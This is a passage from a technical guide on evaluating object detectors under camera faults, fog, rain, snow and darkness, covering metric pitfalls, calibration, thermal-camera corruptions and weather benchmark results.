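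Averaging over classes can hide failures in the same way. In the study by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m's mAP at night was 0.317, the average of an AP of 0.65 for cars, 0.42 for people, 0.14 for buses and 0.06 for trucks. The last two figures are rough because the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Pooling all the objects makes the detector look even better, because more than two-thirds of them were cars. It found about 52% of all objects at night but only 36% of the people, so a pedestrian requirement should use the detection rate for people.

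Some summaries add bias by counting every improvement as zero. Mahin and colleagues do this when they report percentage drops. Faster R-CNN did about 7% better in fog than on clear days, but they list its drop in fog as 0.00. The four published drops average 21.4%, while the actual loss was 19.6%.

Setting gains to zero biases the average even when no condition really improves detection. Suppose the weather has no effect on a detector, and four small tests show changes of +4, −4, +2 and −2 percentage points by chance. The true average change is zero, but setting the two gains to zero gives an average loss of 1.5 points. Smaller tests vary more by chance, so they produce larger false losses.

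A report should include negative drops, meaning gains in performance, rather than discard them, because they can reveal a problem with the comparison. Fog is unlikely to make people and vehicles easier to see. The clear and foggy images came from different collections, so it is more likely that the foggy scenes were easier in other ways. If so, the drops in rain and snow also mix the effect of weather with the effect of changing collections.

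### Whether the scores mean anything

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right: of all the boxes that score 0.8, 80% should be correct. This matters when other software treats the score as a probability. Taylor and colleagues, for example, let the user choose λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. Keeping a box that has probability p of being real costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs p misses. The best rule is therefore to keep the box if

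$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 10, the cut-off is 9.1%. On real foggy images, 17% of the boxes near that cut-off matched actual objects, so the rule dropped some boxes worth keeping.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the N boxes into bins by confidence and compares each bin's precision with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{precision}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\big|$$

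Suppose 100 boxes score 0.8 and 60 of them are correct, while 300 boxes score 0.3 and 90 are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.05, even though the boxes most likely to trigger the brakes are wrong twice as often as their scores imply. According to *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021), ECE is less informative for safety work because the bins with the most boxes dominate it.

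Calibration rankings also depend on the threshold. In tests by Kuzucu and colleagues, the detector with the worst calibration at a threshold of 0.3 had the best at 0.7. They also describe a variant, LaECE, that compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes, so that high confidence must also reflect accurate box placement. Calibration error also depends on whether boxes or images are weighted equally. For one detector, Zhang and Su's results imply an error of 0.105 with equal weight per box and 0.081 with equal weight per image.

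The most serious limitation of expected calibration error (ECE) is that it excludes missed objects, such as a pedestrian for whom the detector produces no box. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) also identifies this gap. In the study by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m's ECE improved from 0.021 on clear days to 0.014 at night, while its mAP fell by more than half. Good calibration is worth requiring when a later component uses the scores, but only alongside a minimum detection probability.

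### Which score belongs in the contract

People who use target recognition usually want to know how many targets it finds and how often it raises a false alarm. AP measures neither, and it also depends on how common targets are in the test. A detector that finds 80% of pedestrians and produces one false box in every ten images has a precision of 0.8/0.9, or 89%, on a busy street with one pedestrian per image. On a country road with one pedestrian per 100 images, its precision falls to 7%, and AP falls with it, even though its detection probability and false alarms per image are unchanged.

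"False alarm rate" has several meanings, so the contract must define it. *Designing an Objective-Driven Test Method for the Comparative Performance Evaluation* (2024), which covers counter-drone systems, defines it as the share of alarms that are false. One false alarm among ten alarms is a rate of 10%, but if it is the only alarm in a week without drones, the rate is 100%. Research on small infrared targets commonly uses the share of pixels that the detector wrongly marks as target. At ten per million, a 640 × 512 image has about three such pixels on average. The same average could come from a 9-pixel false target in every third image or a 330-pixel one in every hundredth. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) warns that this measure can undercount small false targets and penalise large ones too heavily.

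A count of false alarms per hour or per area is easier to judge, because someone or something has to respond to each one. The crossing requirement in an earlier section allowed one false box per 1,000 images. At ten images per second, that is 36 false boxes an hour, although several may come from the same poster.

| Use | Suitable contract term |
|---|---|
| Automatic braking | Share of pedestrians found in time; false braking events per hour |
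| Guard watching a perimeter | Share of intruders found; false alarms per hour |
| Aircraft searching for boats | Share of boats found; false alarms per square kilometre |
| Detector bought as a component, with the threshold still to be set | AP50 for each class and condition, on an agreed set of images |

For the first three, the supplier should fix the threshold before the test and keep it for every condition, unless the delivered system can change it on its own. To compare rival detectors fairly, a buyer can set each one's threshold to give the same false alarm rate on a separate set of images, then count how many targets each one finds.

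Average precision (AP) suits a buyer who will choose the confidence threshold later and wants good results over a range of settings. It also suits developers comparing versions during training. The buyer still needs a second test once the threshold is set, because a good AP in fog doesn't show that a threshold chosen in clear weather will work there.

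## Testing against noise, blur and other camera faults

Camera faults are the easiest conditions to test because software can add them to already labelled images. The tester compares results for the same pedestrians with and without the fault, so a lower score can't come from harder scenes, as it might when the clear and foggy images come from different collections. The weakness of this method is that simulated faults only imitate real ones. A detector that performs well with a blur filter, for example, may fail with a loose lens.

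### Running the test

1. Choose the faults from the list of conditions, such as a noisy sensor or a dirty lens.
2. Measure how bad each fault gets on the production camera, and set the severity levels to cover that range.
3. Apply each fault at each level to a set of clean, labelled images.
4. Run the detector on every version, with its weights and confidence threshold frozen.
5. Plot the score against severity and find the worst level at which the detector still meets the requirement.

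Many published tests skip step 2 and use whatever levels the software offers. Noise is fairly simple to measure. Suppose a thermal camera's noise is 0.05 °C and its image spreads a 20 °C range over 256 grey levels. One degree then covers 12.8 levels, so the noise is about 0.6 of a level. If the whole scene spans only 2 °C at night, automatic contrast stretching makes the same noise ten times larger, or 6.4 levels. A noise test for this camera should therefore run from about 0.6 to 6.4 levels, with some margin above.

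For a turning camera, the length of the motion blur in pixels is

$$b = \frac{\omega\,t}{\theta}$$

where ω is the turning rate, t the exposure time and θ the angle that one pixel covers. The small thermal camera in the section on range models covers 0.67 thousandths of a radian per pixel. If it turns at 20° per second with an effective exposure of 10 milliseconds, the blur is about 5 pixels long. A person 100 metres away is only 7.5 pixels wide. The person's own walking adds about a fifth of a pixel, so most of the blur comes from the vehicle turning.

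The tester should add noise at the camera's full resolution. If the detector shrinks a 1,280-pixel-wide image to 640 pixels by averaging blocks of four pixels, random noise falls by half before it reaches the network. Adding the same noise after shrinking would expose the network to twice as much noise as intended.

The order in which software applies the faults also matters. In a camera, the lens blurs the image before the sensor adds noise. If the software adds noise first, the blur smooths away much of it.

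Even standard tools need checking. Becker and colleagues measured how much each severity level changes an image and found several irregular scales. The common "elastic transform" fault distorts the image more at levels 1 and 2 than at levels 3 to 5. It also moves objects without moving their true boxes, so a detector can be penalised for finding an object in its new position. In a set of simulated camera faults, a gamma error (a mistake in how the camera converts light to grey levels) is strong at level 1 and nearly invisible at level 2. In a third set, "colour shift" and several other faults caused no measurable change at any level, so any detector would pass those tests.

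Applying 15 faults at five levels to COCO's 5,000 validation images produces 375,000 images. Giving each image only one fault at one level takes less computation but leaves about 67 images for each combination, too few to judge performance on a rare class reliably.

The curve of detection rate against noise can also guide maintenance. Suppose a detector finds 97% of people in clean images, 95% with noise of 6 grey levels and 82% with noise of 10. If the requirement is 95%, the operator knows to replace or recalibrate the camera before its noise exceeds 6 grey levels.

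### Results on ordinary photographs

The usual method comes from Michaelis and colleagues, who took 15 corruptions from a test for image classifiers and applied them to three collections of labelled photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: low contrast, elastic transform, pixelation and JPEG compression

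Michaelis and colleagues do not allow developers to train on any of the test faults, because they want to measure how a detector copes with faults that were not in its training data. They provide four other faults for use during development. A buyer who already knows that the lens will get dirty should want the supplier to train on dirty lenses, but can still keep a few undisclosed faults for the final test.

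The detectors kept roughly 30% to 60% of their clean scores. The table compares some of these results with newer ones from *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), all on COCO.

| Detector | Source | Clean mAP | Mean degraded mAP | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | Michaelis and colleagues | 0.404 | 0.201 | 50% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | Michaelis and colleagues | 0.506 | 0.327 | 65% |
| Faster R-CNN | *Suppress and Diversify* | 0.376 | 0.175 | 47% |
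| YOLOv5s | *Suppress and Diversify* | 0.398 | 0.199 | 50% |
| YOLOv8s | *Suppress and Diversify* | 0.461 | 0.255 | 55% |

YOLOv8s scores higher than the older Faster R-CNN on both clean and degraded images, but degradation still cuts its score nearly in half. The "s" marks a small version built for speed, so larger versions probably do better. Hybrid Task Cascade, the best detector in the 2019 test, had a stronger feature network, better-designed later stages and extra training data. A stronger feature network also raised the share of its score that Faster R-CNN retained, as the previous section described, but Michaelis and colleagues found that improving only the later stages left that share at about 50%. They reason that once a fault has damaged the features, the later stages can't recover the lost information.

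Detectors that accept class names as free text have the same problem, despite their very large training sets. *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) reports an average score of 0.206 over the 15 corruptions for Grounding DINO, one such detector. Grounding DINO scored 0.442 in simulated fog, 0.137 with Gaussian noise and 0.053 with pixelation. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports that the score of another, YOLO-World, fell almost to zero under strong noise and pixelation.

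How much a corruption changes the pixels is a poor guide to how much it harms detection. By Becker and colleagues' measurements, the strongest simulated fog shifts a typical pixel by about 66 grey levels out of 255 and the strongest pixelation by about 17, yet pixelation did far more damage to Grounding DINO. Fog changes the whole image but leaves most outlines in place, while pixelation destroys them. Michaelis and colleagues found the same pattern with impulse noise, which alters few pixels but does great damage. Across their corruptions, detectors retained, if anything, a slightly higher share of their performance where the pixels changed more.

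*Differences in Detection* (2026) found that medium Gaussian noise strongly affected a detector even though its feature network had been designed to resist corruption. The detector also detected some objects in the noisy images that it had missed in the clean ones. These new detections offset losses in a net score, so a test report should also count the objects that the detector found in the clean images but missed in the noisy ones.

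Most of these scores are average precisions, so they don't measure how many targets are still detected at the confidence threshold used in operation. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) and Becker and colleagues both kept every box with a confidence above 0.001.

### Thermal detectors

Medeiros and colleagues built two thermal-image versions of these tests, LLVIP-C and FLIR-C. LLVIP-C uses 3,463 images of pedestrians from surveillance cameras, at 1,280 × 1,024 pixels. FLIR-C uses 1,013 images of people, cars, bicycles and dogs from a car's thermal camera, at 640 × 512 pixels. They applied 14 of the 15 corruptions, omitting frosted-glass blur because it was slow to compute.

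Medeiros and colleagues took detectors trained on colour photographs from COCO and continued training them on thermal images, a step called fine-tuning. The table gives the AP50 of the fine-tuned Faster R-CNN.

| Corruption | LLVIP-C, severity 5 | FLIR-C, severity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.937 | 0.776 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.675 | 0.281 |
| Shot noise | 0.648 | 0.157 |
| Impulse noise | 0.713 | 0.132 |
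| Defocus blur | 0.805 | 0.525 |
| Motion blur | 0.783 | 0.517 |
| Zoom blur | 0.112 | 0.180 |
| Snow | 0.135 | 0.079 |
| Frost | 0.473 | 0.339 |
| Fog | 0.509 | 0.736 |
| Brightness | 0.354 | 0.752 |
| Low contrast | 0.000 | 0.755 |
| Elastic transform | 0.924 | 0.697 |
| Pixelation | 0.877 | 0.549 |
| JPEG compression | 0.889 | 0.576 |
| **Mean of the 14** | **0.564** | **0.448** |

People were still detectable in the low-contrast images on which the fine-tuned detector scored zero. The same detector scored 0.475 on those images before fine-tuning, when it had never trained on a thermal image. It also did better than the fine-tuned version in simulated snow (0.337 against 0.135), fog and brightness. Fine-tuning raised the score on clean thermal images by 0.225, from 0.712, but removed some of the robustness the network already had. A buyer who compared only clean scores would miss this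 loss. Averaging the weights of the two versions recovers much of the lost robustness, as a later section explains.

Two other fine-tuned detectors, FCOS and RetinaNet, scored 0.01 or less at low contrast, so the failure isn't peculiar to Faster R-CNN.

Scores on corrupted images also varied much more than scores on clean ones. Medeiros and colleagues report a spread of 0.009 for clean images, 0.075 for Gaussian noise and 0.101 for fog, presumably across repeated training runs. Two detectors trained the same way could therefore score about the same on clean images but differ by 0.1 or more in simulated fog. A supplier who retrains the network after the test should repeat the whole test, even if the clean score hasn't changed.

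The two columns use different severities because Medeiros and colleagues recommend a limit of 2 for FLIR-C. Its images are already compressed JPEGs, which level 5 can destroy completely, and both the original and the fine-tuned detectors scored lower on FLIR-C than on LLVIP-C at that level. The first reason is sound, but the second is risky because ending the test where detectors begin to fail leaves out the severities at which they fail. Measuring the range of degradation from the camera would settle the limit without using any detector's score.

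The different levels also prevent a direct comparison of the two cameras. The LLVIP-C images lost far more contrast than the FLIR-C images, so the cameras may not explain why low contrast ruined detection in LLVIP-C but did little harm in FLIR-C. Where FLIR-C scores lower despite its milder level, as with noise and compression, the results are better evidence of a real difference. Resolution may be part of the cause, since a given blur or pixel block covers a larger share of a target in a smaller image.

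### Compression, blur and very small targets

JPEG compression lowered the fine-tuned detector's score by 0.048 on LLVIP-C at the strongest level, but by 0.200 on FLIR-C at level 2. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and discards fine detail within each block, so a second round of compression starts from an image that has already lost detail. A target only a few pixels wide can resemble the fine detail that JPEG discards.

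Liu and colleagues tested networks that detect such tiny infrared targets by marking their pixels, so the score is the IoU between the marked shape and the true one. The table gives results for one of these networks, DNANet, after ordinary training on two datasets.

| Fault | NUAA | NUDT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.766 | 0.936 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Defocus blur | 0.249 | 0.080 |
| Motion blur | 0.270 | 0.308 |
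| Low contrast | 0.304 | 0.544 |
| Pixelation | 0.576 | 0.334 |
| JPEG compression | 0.619 | 0.249 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that these networks are robust to compression and pixelation. The NUAA results support this, but on NUDT compression cut DNANet's score by nearly three-quarters. They also conclude that defocus does more harm than motion blur. The difference is large on NUDT and slight on NUAA, but in the LLVIP-C pedestrian test motion blur did slightly more harm. It is therefore unsafe to leave a fault out of a test on one dataset because it ranked low on another.

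Noise nearly wiped out detection on both collections, while Faster R-CNN kept 72% of its score under the strongest Gaussian noise on LLVIP-C. Target size probably explains much of the difference. If a target covers n pixels, is brighter than its background by C grey levels, and each pixel has independent noise of σ, its signal-to-noise ratio after averaging over the target is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{C\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

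With C and σ both at 20 levels, a person 30 pixels wide and 80 tall has a ratio of 49, while a target of 3 × 3 pixels has a ratio of 3. Random noise reaches a ratio of 3 in about one patch in 740, so an image of 640 × 512 pixels would contain roughly 440 patches of noise at least as bright as the average 3 × 3 target. A brightness threshold alone cannot separate the target from all of these patches.

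### Visible and infrared images under the same faults

*AVID* (Raghavan, Rao and Selvi, 2026) compares visible and infrared images directly, using 32,040 pairs of frames of birds and drones filmed from the ground. About two-thirds of the targets are between 8 and 16 pixels across. The companion test, AVID-C, applies seven faults at five levels to the visible image, the infrared image or both.

They did not run a detector. For each labelled target, they cut out a small square around it, reduced the square to eight numbers, and measured how much the numbers for birds overlap with those for drones. The result is an upper limit on the error of an ideal classifier:

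$$P_{\text{error}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-D}$$

D is the distance between the two groups of numbers, assuming each follows a bell-shaped distribution. If the groups are identical, D is zero and the limit is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

| Fault at severity 5 | Visible | Infrared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.329 | 0.198 |
| Speckle noise | 0.375 | 0.222 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.321 | 0.189 |
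| Uneven illumination | 0.304 | 0.245 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.186 | 0.204 |
| Motion blur | 0.222 | 0.215 |
| Camera shake | 0.224 | 0.224 |

Noise made birds and drones much harder to tell apart in visible images but only slightly harder in infrared ones. Blur affected both types of image about equally. Part of the difference for speckle noise may come from how the software works, because speckle grows with brightness and a daytime sky is bright in visible images but often dark in infrared ones.

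Raghavan and colleagues state that their figures are not detector accuracy, and the figures do not show that infrared detectors tolerate noise. The calculation starts from the target's known position, whereas a detector has to find the target among hundreds of noisy patches. It also reduces each square to eight numbers, which averages out much of the noise. A network that has to search a noisy infrared image can score near zero, as DNANet did.

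The AVID-C paper also compares its noise levels with the noise already in the clean frames, which few benchmarks do. The estimated noise in a clean frame was 0.30 grey levels for visible images and 0.64 for infrared. AVID-C's Gaussian noise ranges from 5 levels, which is 16.6 times the visible estimate and 7.8 times the infrared one, to 40 levels. The camera in the earlier example, which has noise of 0.05 °C, would reach 5 levels if it stretched a 2.6 °C range across the grey scale, which is plausible on a cold night. It would reach 40 levels only if the range were a third of a degree. Most of the AVID-C noise scale is therefore beyond normal use for that camera, though an operator with a noisier or ageing sensor might need more of it.

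### Faults that a thermal camera cannot have

The 15 standard corruptions imitate faults in visible photographs. Applied to thermal images, some of them show things that no thermal camera would record.

| Software fault | What happens in a thermal camera |
|---|---|
| Snow | The software paints white flakes. If white means hot, the image shows hot snow. |
| Frost | The software overlays photographs of ice crystals. Ice on a thermal lens blocks heat and is too close to be in focus. |
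| Fog | The software adds a pale haze. Real fog weakens the target's radiation and emits its own, according to its temperature. |
| Zoom blur | Only a camera that zooms during the exposure can produce it. |
| Impulse noise | Faulty sensing elements cause similar specks, but usually in the same places in every frame. |
| Low contrast | Target and background can be equally warm, but the camera's noise does not shrink along with the difference. |

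These mismatches affect the headline figures. Snow and zoom blur are two of the three worst results for Faster R-CNN on LLVIP-C. Without them, the same detector's mean rises from 0.564 to 0.638. Liu and colleagues left weather out of their test because they considered infrared imaging almost insensitive to it. This avoids artificial snow, but fog and humid air do absorb heat radiation, so it is better to test weather with real images.

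Low-contrast results need particular care because low contrast also occurs in real use and produced the worst score. Suppose a person is 5 °C warmer than the background and the camera's noise is 0.05 °C, a ratio of 100. If the temperature difference falls to 0.5 °C, the ratio falls to 10. The camera's contrast stretching then brightens both the person and the noise, so the detector receives a grainy image with normal contrast. Software that cuts the contrast of a finished image to a tenth also shrinks the noise, so the ratio stays near 100 apart from rounding errors, and the image is dull but clean. A score of zero on the dull image shows a real weakness, but it is poor evidence of how the detector would perform on the grainy one.

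### Modelling the camera

A more realistic test applies each fault at the stage where it arises in the camera. For a thermal camera, a simple model of the value at row i and column j is

$$y_{ij} = G\big(a_{ij}\,(h * x)_{ij} + b_{ij} + n_{ij}\big)$$

Here x is the radiation from the scene, and h represents blur from the lens and from motion. Each sensing element multiplies what it receives by its own gain a and adds its own offset b. The noise n changes from frame to frame. G represents all later processing by the camera's electronics, including contrast stretching, rounding and compression. A tester can measure most of these parts separately and then vary one at a time. Severity has a physical unit, such as degrees for noise or pixels for smear. The contrast problem disappears because the noise enters before the stretching.

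**Non-uniformity** is the unevenness caused by differences in a and b. It can appear as stripes, grain or a gradual change in brightness across the image. Many thermal cameras correct it by briefly closing a shutter and measuring the pattern, but the pattern drifts as the camera warms up. The tester can point the camera at a surface of uniform temperature, record the pattern at intervals after each correction, and add the recorded patterns to clean images. Unlike random noise, a fixed pattern hardly changes between frames, so requiring three detections in five frames gives little protection against it.

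Few published results cover non-uniformity. The closest are for uneven illumination in AVID-C, which resembles the slow kind of brightness change. It was the most harmful of the seven faults for infrared images, raising the error limit from 0.162 to 0.245. Stripes and grain could have quite different effects.

**Dirt** also needs a physical description. A speck on the lens is too close to be in focus, so it dims a broad area of the image instead of hiding a sharp patch. If dirt blocks 30% of the light or heat heading for one part of the image, the contrast there falls by 30%. On a thermal camera, the dirt also emits radiation that adds to the image. In the lens-obstruction fault that Becker and colleagues tested, a typical pixel shifts by 41 grey levels at severity level 1 and 43 at severity level 5, although another measure of visual difference nearly doubles. As with scratches, the share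 of the lens covered would be a more useful scale.

Becker and colleagues found that simulated camera and system faults, such as broken sensors and memory errors, could cause abrupt failures that the standard corruptions don't reproduce. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), the detectors tolerated banding well, and four of them kept an average precision of at least 0.70 on strongly unsharpened images. However, all the detectors performed worse under some faults, and none was significantly more robust than the others. Choosing a different detector therefore doesn't remove the need to test against the actual camera's faults.

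**Motion blur** has been modelled more carefully. In *Impact of motion blur on recognition rates of CNN-based TOD classifier models*, Wegner and Keßler (2023) simulated steady motion, jitter and back-and-forth vibration, then added lens blur and sensor noise. They moved either the target alone, which leaves the background sharp, or the whole image, as a shaking camera would. Their networks classified triangles, as in the laboratory test described earlier, and the recognition rate differed between the two cases. Applying a blur filter to the whole image tests only the effect of camera shake.

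For visible-light cameras, *RAW-Adapter* (2025) introduced a benchmark that adds sensor noise, sensor damage and blur to raw camera data, before the camera converts it into an ordinary picture. Earlier benchmarks mostly altered the finished picture. But this method needs labelled raw images, and many collections keep only the processed ones. The FLIR-C images, for example, had already been through JPEG compression, which can't be reversed.

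### Comparing simulated faults with real ones

Medeiros and colleagues acknowledge that their corruptions, though based on a physical model, may miss noise specific to particular hardware, and they suggest adding real thermal faults such as a fogged lens. None of the detector benchmarks above compares a simulated camera fault with the same fault in a real camera on the same scene.

The closest evidence concerns weather and darkness. Michaelis and colleagues trained one detector on ordinary photographs and another on the same photographs plus copies repainted in random artistic styles. On street scenes corrupted by software, the second scored 0.050 higher. On real driving images, it scored 0.004 higher in rain, 0.006 higher in snow and 0.010 higher at night. The software test predicted the improvement but not its size. The images came from different collections and much of the real weather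 was mild, so the gains need not match. But a supplier who reports a large gain on simulated faults has not shown an equally large gain on the road.

A buyer can check a simulation without much equipment. The tester films a scene with a clean lens, then films it again with a dirty cover over the lens. Software adds simulated dirt to the clean images, and the detector runs on all three sets. If the scene can't be repeated exactly, the tester can use a projector to show recorded scenes to the camera, as Wegner, Wiehn and Keßler did to compare thermal cameras.

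The comparison should cover individual targets as well as totals. Suppose the detector finds all of 100 pedestrians through a clean lens, but misses 20 through real dirt and 20 through simulated dirt. The detection rates are equal, but if only four pedestrians are missed in both tests, that overlap is no more than chance would produce, and the simulation has failed to reproduce what makes a person hard to see through dirt. The totals might then stop matching when the supplier changes the detector. If 15 or more are missed in both tests, the tester has better grounds for using the software to simulate other amounts of dirt.

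## Testing in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Weather is harder to test than a camera fault because it changes the scene as well as the image. Software can blur a photograph of a dry street without changing anything else. In real rain, the road reflects headlights, people carry umbrellas and fewer people are out. Testing in real rain therefore measures the effect of several changes at once. Simulation isolates one change, but it may not resemble the real one.

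### What a visible-light camera records

Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between a pedestrian and the camera, and scatter daylight into it. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, describe both effects with Koschmieder's law, the standard model in fog simulators:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here, I is the brightness the camera records, J the brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog itself, d the distance and β the strength of the scattering. If visibility is V metres by BSI's definition, β is about 3/V.

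Suppose a dark coat has a brightness of 40 grey levels and the wall behind it has a brightness of 100, a difference of 60 levels in clear air. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, that difference shrinks to 28 levels at 25 metres from the camera, 13 at 50 metres and 3 at 100 metres, while the camera's noise does not shrink with it.

Rain affects the image both as it falls and when it lands on the lens or windscreen. A 2-millimetre drop falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so it travels 65 millimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. If each pixel covers a thousandth of a radian, a drop 2 metres away leaves a streak about 32 pixels long and one pixel wide. A drop 20 metres away leaves a faint mark 3 pixels long, and many such marks merge into a haze. Drops on the glass usually degrade the image more, because each one bends the light and smears the part of the scene behind it. Streaks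 change from frame to frame, so a rule that requires three detections in five frames can tolerate them, but a drop on the glass can hide the same pedestrian in all five.

Falling snow hides parts of a target, and snow on the ground changes the background. A dark coat stands out better against snow than against asphalt, while a white car may be almost invisible. Snow can also cover the lower half of a parked car, so its outline no longer matches those of the cars in the training images.

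At night the camera collects too little light. A pixel that collects N photons has a random variation of about √N, so its signal-to-noise ratio is also about √N. If the light falls from 10,000 photons per pixel to 100, the ratio falls from 100 to 10. A longer exposure collects more photons but lengthens motion blur in proportion. Headlights add light unevenly and may light a pedestrian's legs but leave the head and shoulders dark.

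### What a thermal camera escapes

A thermal camera needs no light, so darkness itself costs it nothing, although the temperature differences it relies on can fade overnight. Its performance in fog depends mainly on the size of the droplets relative to the wavelength:

$$x = \frac{\pi D}{\lambda}$$

D is the droplet's diameter and λ is the wavelength. A droplet with x well below 1 scatters little. When x is much larger than 1, a droplet blocks about as much radiation at one wavelength as at another.

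*Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a French fog chamber that can produce "radiation fog", with a mean droplet diameter of 2 micrometres, and "advection fog", with a mean of 6 micrometres. For green light, the ratio of droplet circumference to wavelength, x, is about 11 and 34 respectively, so both fogs block it strongly. For thermal radiation at 10 micrometres, x is 0.6 and 1.9, so a thermal camera should have a large advantage in the finer fog and a smaller one in the coarser fog. It has no advantage in rain, where x exceeds 600 for a 2-millimetre drop.

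The most optimistic figures are calculated. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) models a fog that blocks half the visible light within about a metre, and concludes that it does not significantly affect thermal transmission. Visibility in this fog would be only about 4 metres by BSI's definition. The conclusion depends on the droplet sizes in the model, and a fog with larger droplets could block much more thermal radiation. The paper also warns that condensation on the lens blocks thermal radiation, and that cold, moist air can chill the camera enough to affect it.

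Performance also depends on the infrared band. *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) rates long-wave infrared above mid-wave for seeing through smoke and airborne particles, but favours mid-wave at ranges of 10 kilometres or more in most conditions. Mid-wave radiation also passes through humid air better, according to *Meta-optical Imaging at Thermal Wavelengths* (2024). Humidity can outweigh the benefits of thermal imaging. In the Florida field test described earlier, observers could detect towers less than half as far away in long-wave images as in near-infrared ones, mainly because of humidity.

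Short-wave infrared cameras record reflected light, like visible-light cameras, but at wavelengths of about 1.4 to 3 micrometres. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) suggests that in theory they penetrate fog better than visible-light cameras. However, at 1.6 micrometres, x is still about 4 for the chamber's finer droplets, so the gain may be small.

| Condition | Visible-light camera | Long-wave thermal camera |
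|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Noise, motion blur, glare | No direct effect |
| Fog with fine droplets | Contrast falls quickly with distance | Much smaller loss |
| Fog with coarse droplets | Contrast falls quickly with distance | Moderate to severe loss |
| Rain | Streaks, drops on the glass, reflections | Streaks, water on the lens, smaller temperature differences |
| Snow | Hidden targets, white background | Hidden targets, but people stand out against cold ground |
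| Humid air | Little effect at road distances | Absorption, mainly at long range |

A buyer still has to measure how these effects on the image change the detector's performance. A fog chamber makes this measurement repeatable, because the operator can set the visibility and measure it continuously. The French chamber is only 30 metres long, too short to test detection of a person crossing 50 metres away. But the share of light that fog removes depends only on distance divided by visibility, so fog with a visibility of 60 metres removes the same share over 30 metres as fog with a visibility of 100 metres does over 50. The tester must then correct for size, since a person at 30 metres looks two-thirds taller than at 50.

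### From clear American roads to Swiss weather

Mahin and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of detectors in real bad weather. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of American driving video, and tested them without further training on images of fog, rain, snow and darkness from ACDC, a dataset recorded in Switzerland (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021). The table gives mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5 and its drop in each condition.

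| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Average in bad conditions | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 0.437 | 0.73 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 0.501 | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 0.509 | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 0.450 | 0.80 |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 0.192 | 0.69 |

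All five detectors did worst at night, and fog seemed almost harmless.

The fog result is misleading about pedestrians. The next table gives the range of losses across the five detectors for each class, with the number of test objects in brackets.

| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0–11% (2,134) | 6–15% (7,197) | 0% (2,371) | 22–34% (2,000) |
| People | 9–13% (238) | 21–27% (1,826) | 1–11% (778) | 35–49% (829) |
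| Trucks | 0–12% (401) | 2–39% (553) | 24–40% (173) | 73–91% (22) |
| Buses | 0% (23) | 51–68% (200) | 45–66% (68) | 77–88% (57) |

Every detector got worse at finding people in fog. YOLO11m found 55% of them on clear days and 45% in fog, but its overall score went up. That score is a mean that gives each class equal weight, so 23 buses counted as much as 2,134 cars. Without the buses, its score would have fallen from 0.701 to 0.686.

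Rare classes distort the night result in the other direction. YOLO11m's mean for cars and people alone fell by 27% at night, half the overall drop of 54%. The rest of the drop comes from buses and trucks, which appear so rarely at night that the confidence intervals for their scores would be very wide.

The transformer DETR scored only 0.280 on clear days, less than half the score of any YOLO model, but this is weak evidence about transformers in general because DETR was probably undertrained. Mahin and colleagues gave all five detectors the same learning rate and 100 passes through the training data, whereas DETR's developers used a much lower rate and trained for longer. Each detector was also trained only once, so the small differences between YOLOv8m and YOLO11m could easily be due to chance.

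### How much of the loss is weather?

The country and the camera changed along with the weather. Sakaridis and colleagues used a GoPro on Swiss roads, and a detector trained in the United States might do worse there even in sunshine. The results for buses suggest that this happened. In snow, the detectors lost almost nothing on cars but about half their score on buses. A bus is bigger than a car, so snow alone ought to hide it less. The score for buses may have dropped because Swiss buses look too different from American ones.

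ACDC helps separate the effect of bad conditions from the effect of a new place and camera. For each image in bad conditions, it includes one taken at nearly the same spot on a clear day, matched by GPS. Suppose a detector finds 80% of cars on clear American roads, 70% on clear Swiss roads and 60% in Swiss fog. Ten percentage points of the loss then come from the change of place and camera, and ten from the fog. Mahin and colleagues compared only the first and last of these conditions. The paired images aren't perfect matches, because Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the camera outside the windscreen at night and on clear days, but behind it in fog, rain and snow.

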